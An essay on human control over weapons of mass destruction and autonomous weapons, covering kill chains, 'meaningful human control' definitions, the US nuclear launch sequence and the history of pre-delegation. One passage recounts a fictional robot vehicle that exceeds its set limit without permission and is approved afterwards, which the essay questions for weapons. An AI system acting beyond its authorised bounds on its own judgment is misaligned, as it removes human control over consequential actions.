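# Human control over weapons of mass destruction and the delegation of tactical decisions to machines

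## Who decides to use force, and what can be handed to a machine

Human control over weapons of mass destruction is the principle that people must decide whether a state uses its most destructive weapons. Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and, in the United Nations' 1948 wording, future weapons of comparable destructive effect, though the limits of the category are disputed. For nuclear weapons, the principle has wide support, at least on paper. The Arms Control Association (2026), in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, lists statements in its favour from the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and similar ones from India and Pakistan. Armed forces do, however, delegate many battlefield decisions. Junior commanders choose targets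 without asking their head of state, and some weapons open fire without a further human order.

### Two incoming missiles

If American satellites detected long-range missiles launched from Russia, the president alone would decide how to respond, and neither the military nor Congress could overrule that decision. Officers would connect the president to an emergency conference, where the defense secretary and senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would describe the possible attack and set out the options. The president could retaliate before the missiles landed or, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, "ride out" the attack and respond with the forces that survived. The Congressional Research Service puts the missiles' flight time at around 30 minutes, and at perhaps half that for missiles launched from submarines near the American coast.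 Detection, discussion and the launch procedure would take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers three kilometres in about ten seconds. To stop missiles that get past the fleet's outer defences, American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that first went to sea in 1980. In automatic operation, it fires without a sailor approving the shot. The U.S. Navy, in its fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that does its own searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, firing and kill assessment. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds.

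Both decisions must be made quickly in response to an incoming missile. They differ in their level of command and in who or what makes them.

### The chain of command

An order to use force passes down a chain of command, from the head of state through the senior commanders to the people who fire. Some people take part in the decision without belonging to that chain. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Congress in 2021 that for a nuclear launch he was only in a "chain of communication". He would advise the president and help authenticate the order, but the president did not need his agreement. Under this system, called centralised control, only the highest political authority can decide to use a weapon. It has been written US policy since 1948, as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

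Most military decisions are delegated. Delegation gives a lower commander or a machine the authority to decide within set limits. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the modern practice to nineteenth-century Prussia, where Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke wanted his commanders to work from general directives instead of detailed orders because the battlefield had become too large for one man to direct. Western armies now call this mission command. The superior sets the aim, and the subordinate chooses how to reach it. A state can delegate nuclear decisions too. Pre-delegation gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, such as the loss of the national leadership.

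A tactical decision concerns a particular engagement on the battlefield, such as whether to shell a farmhouse or fire at an approaching aircraft. A strategic decision concerns the course or kind of war. The size of the weapon does not determine whether a decision is tactical or strategic. Dumbacher gives the yield of the smallest American warheads as 8 kilotons, half that of the Hiroshima bomb. A leader who ordered the use of one against troops in open country would still turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, so the decision is strategic even though the target is on a battlefield.

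### The steps of an attack

Soldiers and engineers divide an attack into a series of steps called the kill chain. The number and names of the steps vary, but a simple version has five: detect, identify, decide, strike and assess. Sensors detect an object, and a person or a computer identifies it, for example as a hostile missile rather than an airliner. The next step is the decision whether to attack. The last step, after the strike, is to assess whether the target needs a second one.

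The Navy's list of the Phalanx's functions closely matches these steps, but it has no separate entry for a decision. The gun fires if its evaluation of the approaching object meets certain criteria. Engineers wrote those criteria beforehand, and the crew switched the gun to automatic. Saying that a machine "decides" is shorthand for the machine's own output triggering the weapon without any further human act.

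The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but machines do a great deal before and after that decision. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and gives and carries out a nuclear order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space for the United States alone. Infrared satellites watch for launches, and ground radars track what is coming. A warning system then combines the data and draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before an assessment goes to the president. Satellites and relay aircraft carry the order to the forces. The Pentagon expects NC3 to meet the competing requirements of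 getting an authorised order through even during an attack and never letting an unauthorised one through.

Some of the software in such a network is a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. Its role resembles General Milley's, since it informs the decision but has no authority over it. Such systems are spreading at every level of command. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting; its chief digital and AI officer described a network of AI agents with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. On the nuclear side, General Anthony Cotton, speaking as head of the US Strategic Command, said that AI would "enable and accelerate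 human decision-making". A person who works with such software may come to accept its output without checking it enough, a tendency that psychologists and engineers call automation bias. That person still formally makes the decision, even though the machine has done most of the work leading to it.

### Autonomous weapons, and the human in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09). The Pentagon also has a narrower class of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has already selected. A "fire and forget" missile is one example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) on autonomous weapons. Nobody steers it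 after launch, but a person has chosen its target. The two classes therefore differ in who selects the target, not in how much the weapon does on its own in flight.

A second vocabulary describes the position of the person:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself, but a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after activation.

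*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, roughly matches the "loop" terms to the Pentagon's. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The American definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapon systems, so the Phalanx remains one even when a sailor is ready to switch it off.

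The human's role often depends on how a force uses a weapon. An older U.S. Navy fact sheet lists the Phalanx gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft, but as a "man-in-the-loop" system against small boats and other slower threats. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in the field, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. By that account, the Altius is used as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could operate as an autonomous one.

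Weapons with nobody in the loop are older than the current interest in AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, arguably met the American definition in the early 1990s. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, meaning a drone that stays in the air over an area until it finds a target. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and hit targets with no radio link to an operator. Some analysts hold that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces in Libya without any data connection to their operators, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was acting autonomously.

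The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw even when the facts are agreed. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because an officer selected the formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones would have to search the area for vehicles that seem to belong to the original formation. It is unclear whether the officer's selection still covers those vehicles or the drones are now selecting targets themselves.

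Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American rules do not require a human in the loop, though people who discuss these weapons in public often assume they do. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. People disagree about what such phrases should require and how they differ from "meaningful human control". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, as DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the document and reported that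 it forecasts a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or, in the terms above, from in the loop to on the loop. The forecast appears in a chapter on the future of targeting, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Two separate questions

People debating these systems often treat two separate questions as one: whether a human or a machine decides, and whether the decision is made at the top of the state or lower down. Each question has two answers, so there are four combinations.

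| | At the top of the state | Lower down |
|---|---|---|
| **A human decides** | A president orders a nuclear strike | A field commander orders an attack on an enemy position |
| **A machine decides** | A central automatic launch system fires nuclear missiles when its sensors register an attack | An autonomous drone finds an enemy vehicle and attacks it |

With a central automatic launch system, the least familiar of the four, a government would set the conditions for a launch once, in peacetime, and a machine would later apply them. Control would be as centralised as it is with a president, since no general or submarine captain would have a say, but no person would judge the particular case. Some members of the US Congress have voiced concern about systems that could authorise a launch automatically. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that the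 use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

The answer to either question can change without changing the answer to the other. Automation, for instance, can move decisions up the chain of command as well as down. Simonetti and Tripodi describe how sensors and global communications let political leaders and distant headquarters follow a fight in real time and direct it in detail, taking over tactical decisions that used to belong to junior officers. Pre-delegation moves a nuclear decision down, from the president to an officer, but in both cases a human still decides. People can also be uneasy about one question alone. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear launches.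 That opinion is about how many people should decide and has no bearing on whether a machine should.

Many governments and military thinkers nevertheless answer both questions together, holding that a decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with human leaders at the top of the state, while commanders may pass some battlefield decisions down the chain of command and on to machines. Of the cases in the table, this allows only the president to decide on nuclear use, but lets the field commander and, within limits, the drone make tactical decisions. Official statements do not always go so far. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording rules out the automatic launch system but would permit a submarine captain with pre-delegated authority to fire. The British government's 2022 promise to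 maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons covers both questions.

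## What "meaningful human control" means

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding of a use of force, and enough time and power to affect it, for it to count as their decision. Official promises of human control rarely specify how much the person in control must know or what they must be able to do. Campaigners and scholars have proposed different tests for meaningful human control, and several governments prefer other terms.

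### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons by Article 36, a campaign group in the United Kingdom. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. It had noticed that two official British positions conflicted. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

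A minister repeated the promise in the House of Commons that June, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). The minister said that some defensive weapons could work automatically, but that a person always set the parameters. Article 36 had already rejected that test. Somebody sets parameters for every mission, even a fully autonomous weapon's, so the test would not rule out any weapon.

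The group proposed three conditions: information, action and accountability. The people behind an attack need to know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aim and the effects the weapon will have there. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These conditions apply to each attack. One attack may hit several objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

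People soon dropped "over individual attacks" from the phrase. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shorter phrase could equally mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions. The difference matters legally because the law of war requires commanders to judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would stretch the idea of "an attack" over larger areas and longer periods, until one legal judgment had to cover many events that nobody could foresee.

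In the same 2016 paper, the group argued from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control. The group also expanded its conditions into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgment, with some chance to intervene; and accountability for the people who make and maintain the system as well as the commander.

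### Tracking and tracing

Such a list does not explain why its elements add up to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, recognise every reason to help and still be unable to go out. The failure to act comes from the agoraphobic person's mind, but not from a process that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a weapon, its software and its operators, which they treat as a single decision process, and set two necessary conditions for control over it.

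They call the first condition tracking. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a soldier relies on a system M to find out whether children are present at a target, and call the statement that they are present P. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

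- If P were false, M would not report P.
- If P were true, M would report P.

M must do more than be right once. The two philosophers cite an image classifier that reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon must track the relevant facts themselves, not just features that usually accompany them, as well as people's reasons for attacking or holding back. If children arrived and gave the commander a reason to stop, the system's behaviour would have to change.

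The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises a moral responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who has to leave a split-second manoeuvre to a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check the system beforehand, or to have others check it. Naming somebody as responsible is not enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver could count as responsible in the required sense only with suitable training and a real technical possibility of acting on that responsibility.

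Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of an attack. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its operator. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which later applied the account to cars, treats tracking as a matter of degree. It bases control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and gives less weight to the causal link between the two. The account is therefore less strict than Article 36's about the human's presence and stricter about how the weapon behaves. A system can be under meaningful human control in this sense and still serve a bad end.

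The account does not specify whose reasons count, and Kozlovski points out that it is deliberately vague about whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. He adds that reasons do not always favour one option. A commander may have to choose between a target of greater military value and one whose destruction would endanger fewer civilians, with no common scale for comparing the two. In such a case, an instruction to follow the relevant reasons does not determine which target a machine should choose.

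### The rival wordings

The American directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than Article 36's "meaningful human control". "Appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation, whereas Article 36 chose "meaningful" partly because it is general. Judgment can come before the weapon is released and need not continue afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote with approval a passage that describes judgment as "more passive" than control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control instead.

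The British government has also moved towards a standard that varies with the situation. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that the government's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy rejects systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a weaker word than "judgement" or "control", because a person can be involved in an attack without judging or controlling anything.

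*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts in the CCW talks had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and "context-appropriate" still lets the standard vary. Because the phrase requires both, a judgment made before launch would not be enough unless a person also had control, but it leaves open whether limits set in advance count as control.

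Hepworth and colleagues, who work in Australia, would replace "control" with "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. They argue that control suits machines with little autonomy and commanders who direct every detail, depends on communications that an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. Under their proposal, the commander states the purpose of the mission, the desired end state and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to get there within those bounds. Accountability then rests on the military unit and its rules as a whole, not on one operator's ability to override the machine. They accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command among soldiers, does not carry over to machines, and propose that commanders instead develop confidence in a machine through testing and training.

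Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, keep the word "control" and extend it to decision-support systems. They argue that the user of such a system must be able to assess whether its reports are true, form a considered judgment of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them and filter its advice. For autonomous weapons, they adopt the standard of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of use, as well as supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

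### Three cases

Applying these definitions to particular decisions makes their differences clearer. In the first case, an operator looks for 20 seconds at a target that a machine has proposed, then approves it. In the second, a commander sends out an autonomous weapon but limits it to one area, one hour and one type of target. In the third, a national leader approves a nuclear strike based on a machine's warning that the leader cannot check. Article 36 and Amoroso and colleagues have discussed similar situations. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions' wording.

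| Does this count as control? | 20-second approval | One area, one hour, one target type | Nuclear strike on an uncheckable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information, action and accountability** | No, if the operator knows little beyond the machine's output | Yes, if the area is small and the commander knows what is in it | No |
| **Tracking and tracing** | Not by the operator; possibly by the commanders who set the procedure | Only if the attack would stop when civilians appeared, or the limits keep them out | No |
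| **"Appropriate levels of human judgment"** | Probably | Yes | In form, since the leader decides |
| **"Context-appropriate human judgement and control"** | Open | Yes, if limits set in advance count as control | Open |
| **"Meaningful human command"** | Probably, through the commander's instructions | Yes | Hardly addressed |
| **Meaningful control extended to decision support** | No | Yes, if a person can also intervene | No |

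The operator and the national leader are both "in the loop", while the commander's weapon may have nobody in the loop. But the commander has more meaningful control than either of them under the conditions set out by Article 36 and by Amoroso and colleagues. A state can therefore lose meaningful control of the nuclear decision even if it reserves that decision for its leader, and a commander may keep meaningful control of an attack after handing it to a machine.

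Amoroso and colleagues draw on reports by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people as targets in the war in Gaza. An anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. According to the same reporting, the system erred in roughly one case in ten, sometimes marking people with a loose connection to militant groups or none. Confirming that a target is male does not show that he is a fighter. If the source's account is right, the operator resembled the one in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Because the evidence is journalism based on anonymous sources, it is stronger as an illustration than as a finding about Israeli practice in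 general.

Twenty seconds is sometimes enough time to approve a target, and an operator who has watched a tank through a camera for an hour may need less. The advocacy group ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision, based on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, those drivers could not build even minimal awareness of their situation, and their comprehension kept improving up to about seven seconds. A 20-second approval would easily exceed ARI's minimum. But establishing whether a man in a house is a combatant is a different task from noticing what is happening on a road, and a minimum time does not help an operator who has no further information to look at.

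The verdict under tracking and tracing is less certain because that account considers more than the operator. Commanders who knew the error rate and chose the procedure could be answerable for the results, and in one sense the system followed their reasons, which included wanting a large supply of targets. Whether it tracked the relevant *moral* reasons depends on whether those include sparing people who were wrongly marked. A court or an army applying the account would have to settle that before deciding whether anybody was in control.

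Armies already own simple weapons that find their own targets. A sensor-fused shell such as the German SMArt 155 searches a set area and strikes the first object that matches its target parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 noted in its 2013 memorandum that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. It still treated limits on place and time as real means of control, because a commander who sends such a weapon into a small, fixed area for a short time can know what else is there.

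An hour is a long time by that standard. People and vehicles enter and leave, and the commander's own aims may change. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, in surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control. It acknowledged that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land, so a commander could have control with a one-hour limit over open water but not in a town. Tracking also makes control depend on the weapon's surroundings. A weapon that responds only to engine heat would attack a bus as readily as a tank, so the limits on its use have to keep buses out of its way. The American wording is the easiest to satisfy, since the commander's decision to deploy the weapon can count as the required judgment.

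"Meaningful human command" also accepts the limited weapon, but the weapon's limits may be less strict than they look. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the radio fails, and the vehicle goes ahead without permission because a delay would defeat the purpose of the mission. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues count the episode as a success. The example does not involve an attack, but a weapon with the same freedom might stay active past its time limit because a target was coming into range, and later approval would not help anyone it had wrongly hit.

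A leader who orders a strike because a machine reports incoming missiles, with no way to check the report, is like the person waiting for the light to come on, but with far more at stake. The leader acts and is answerable, but lacks the information to judge whether the warning is true. The decision fails Nozick's conditionals because the leader would order the same strike if the machine reported missiles when none were coming. Tracing also fails when the leader does not understand what the warning system can and cannot do. A leader who had neglected to have the system tested could, like the pilot, be to blame for that neglect without being in control when the warning came.

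Some proponents of AI in early warning expect faster processing to give the leader more time to think, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. A system with an excellent average record can still raise a false alarm. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that no human observer would make, and their reasoning is often opaque. The leader's staff would have to check the warning, which could use up all the time the machine had saved. The American practice of requiring two independent kinds of sensor is one way to make a warning checkable, although the president relies on others to check it.

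"Meaningful human command" is little help in this case because it governs what a machine may do after a person has given an order, and the fault here is in what the person knew beforehand. The American and CCW phrases do apply to what happens before an order, but they do not explicitly require that the person be able to verify anything.

### Russia's objection

Russia has objected in the Geneva talks that terms such as "meaningful human control" have no settled meaning in international law. The three cases partly support this objection, since the definitions give opposite answers about the same 20 seconds. The uncertainty would also affect the scope of any ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum by the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets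 "without meaningful human control". By that description, nobody can tell which weapons are fully autonomous until the phrase is defined.

Article 36 has never denied that "meaningful human control" is open to interpretation. In 2016, it replied to critics that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states specified the control they wanted, and that "meaningful" was a placeholder for what they should specify.

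A stronger reply is that the law of war already uses standards of this kind. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive. As Article 36 observed in 2013, lawyers and states interpret the rule differently, and its content develops as people argue over it, act on it and respond to what others have done. States could work out what "meaningful human control" requires in the same way, starting with clear cases such as the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

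Proportionality is similarly vague, but it has legal force. States wrote it into a treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and have since argued about how to apply a rule that already binds the treaty's parties. Article 36 conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack, but has since argued that they imply it. The Protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Article 36 takes these to be human beings, who must judge the particular target at the time and be able to call the attack off. Amoroso and colleagues likewise hold that existing law can be read as requiring meaningful control over decision-support systems. If that reading is right, the phrase names a duty states already have, and they can work out its content in practice. If it is wrong, they would first have to agree to be bound,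 and Russia can block agreement in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

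## How nuclear authority is centralised, and when it has been delegated

Every nuclear-armed state needs its weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist and former National Security Council official, named this the always/never problem. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. For example, a code lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one if the code does not arrive. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) add a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more strictly than they control other arms.

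A state can favour "never" by keeping the ability to launch with its top leaders, which Feaver calls assertive control. Specialists say such a system "fails safe" because the weapons are not launched if the leaders die or lose contact with their forces. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can fire them even when they cannot receive orders, so specialists say the system "fails deadly".

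*A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) argues that this pair is too simple, because a state may control its weapons tightly in peacetime and loosen that control in a crisis. It argues that every state has to give its forces the ability to fire at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. The ability to fire is separate from the authority to fire, since a submarine crew may be able to fire without permission, and a general may have permission but lack the code needed to fire.

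### From warning to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates the timing of the American launch sequence in an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a critic of the system.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and alert the warning centres |
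| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
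| 17–18 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

This timetable leaves the president seven minutes to deliberate. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair had earlier put the time at six minutes or less and warned that the briefing beforehand might last only 30 seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best once the warning teams had established that the attack was real. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could land while the president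 was still deliberating.

The land-based missiles are the main reason for the hurry. Russia knows where their silos are, so the missiles must launch before the incoming warheads arrive or risk destruction. Lewis's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives two minutes for launching a land-based missile and twelve for a submarine's. In Blair's timetable, the submarines fire after the first Russian warheads have exploded. They can wait because an enemy cannot easily find them, but they still need somebody alive and in contact to send the order.

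The president carries a card, known as the "biscuit", with a code that only proves the president's identity to the war room. Contrary to a common belief, the president does not carry codes that launch missiles. According to Knight-Boyle, the war room then turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that show the order is genuine. Crews compare the codes that authenticate the order with a sealed card from their own safe.

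Blair pointed out that the war room and its alternates, such as Strategic Command's headquarters, hold all the codes in that message. Crews who find a match assume that the president gave the order, but the match does not prove it. The locks therefore keep crews from firing on their own but do not physically stop senior officers, so centralised control over those officers depends on procedure and obedience. Narang writes that even modern code locks on warheads, which allow only a few wrong tries, only delay a determined holder.

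The two-person rule adds another barrier by requiring at least two people to act together. Each American missile crew has two officers, who must turn their launch keys at the same time. Five crews share responsibility for a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew casts one vote to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. This serves "never" because one treacherous crew cannot launch the missiles alone, and "always" because two crews can still carry out a presidential order if the other three refuse. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people: the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) found the two-person rule common throughout the chain of command, though several states concentrate the legal authority to give the order.

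If an attack destroys the Pentagon's war room, other centres take over. The Congressional Research Service lists the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command centre, and the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines and can control the launch of land-based missiles from the air. These backups make an authorised launch more likely to succeed, but they also increase the number of places from which someone could send a valid order.

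### Where the sequence can fail

The warning that starts the sequence can be wrong. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a warning can deserve very high confidence but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty." Sensors cannot detect whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some newer missiles release gliders that change course, which hides their targets. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast to escape detection altogether.

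According to Blair, key advisers have failed to join emergency conferences in time after missile launches by North Korea and other countries. Sometimes no adviser joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Even advisers who join may only listen unless the president asks for their views.

Officers can also press the president towards retaliation, a practice known as "jamming". General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, described a system designed to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack", although official policy was that the country could absorb the first wave. Defenders of the option to launch promptly reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Both sides accept that the president is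 free to wait, but they disagree about how much that freedom matters when every officer on the call expects an order within minutes.

Later steps have failed in smaller ways. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his identification code for months, and after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his code from a hospital rubbish bin. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

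A president who wanted to strike first would have no such deadline, and experts disagree about the safeguards. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask why the president was calling, bring in advisers and refuse an illegal order. Blair thought this a weak protection. The war room sends the order straight to the firing crews, and a general who received it at the same moment could hardly cancel it in time, so Kehler's questions could work only before the order left the Pentagon. Military lawyers have also already approved the prepared strike plans, which makes an order to carry one out look lawful.

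### American pre-delegation

The first decisions to use nuclear weapons were partly decentralised, though some supporters of presidential control talk as if such decisions could not be. In July 1945 General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic air forces in the Pacific, received a directive approved by the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. It instructed him to bomb one of four Japanese cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop further bombs when they were ready. President Harry Truman allowed the bombings, but Knight-Boyle shows from the documents that he did not start the process that produced the order. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop, and the 1948 policy stated in writing that the decision was the president's.

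Truman wanted to restrain generals who might be too eager to use the bomb. Today the main argument for the president's sole authority is that one person can respond faster than several. President John F. Kennedy saw little logic in the arrangement, and told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that "history had given him this power".

By then Kennedy had inherited a system that delegated some of the power to the military. In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He later approved wider instructions that allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. Early warning barely existed, and communications were too poor to guarantee that an order would arrive. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions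 himself and told his defense secretary that the commanders must all understand them the same way.

According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held delegated authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Some interpreted it broadly. General Curtis LeMay, then head of the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike on his own judgment, whereas the instructions provided for a response. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing substantial Soviet action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the White House.

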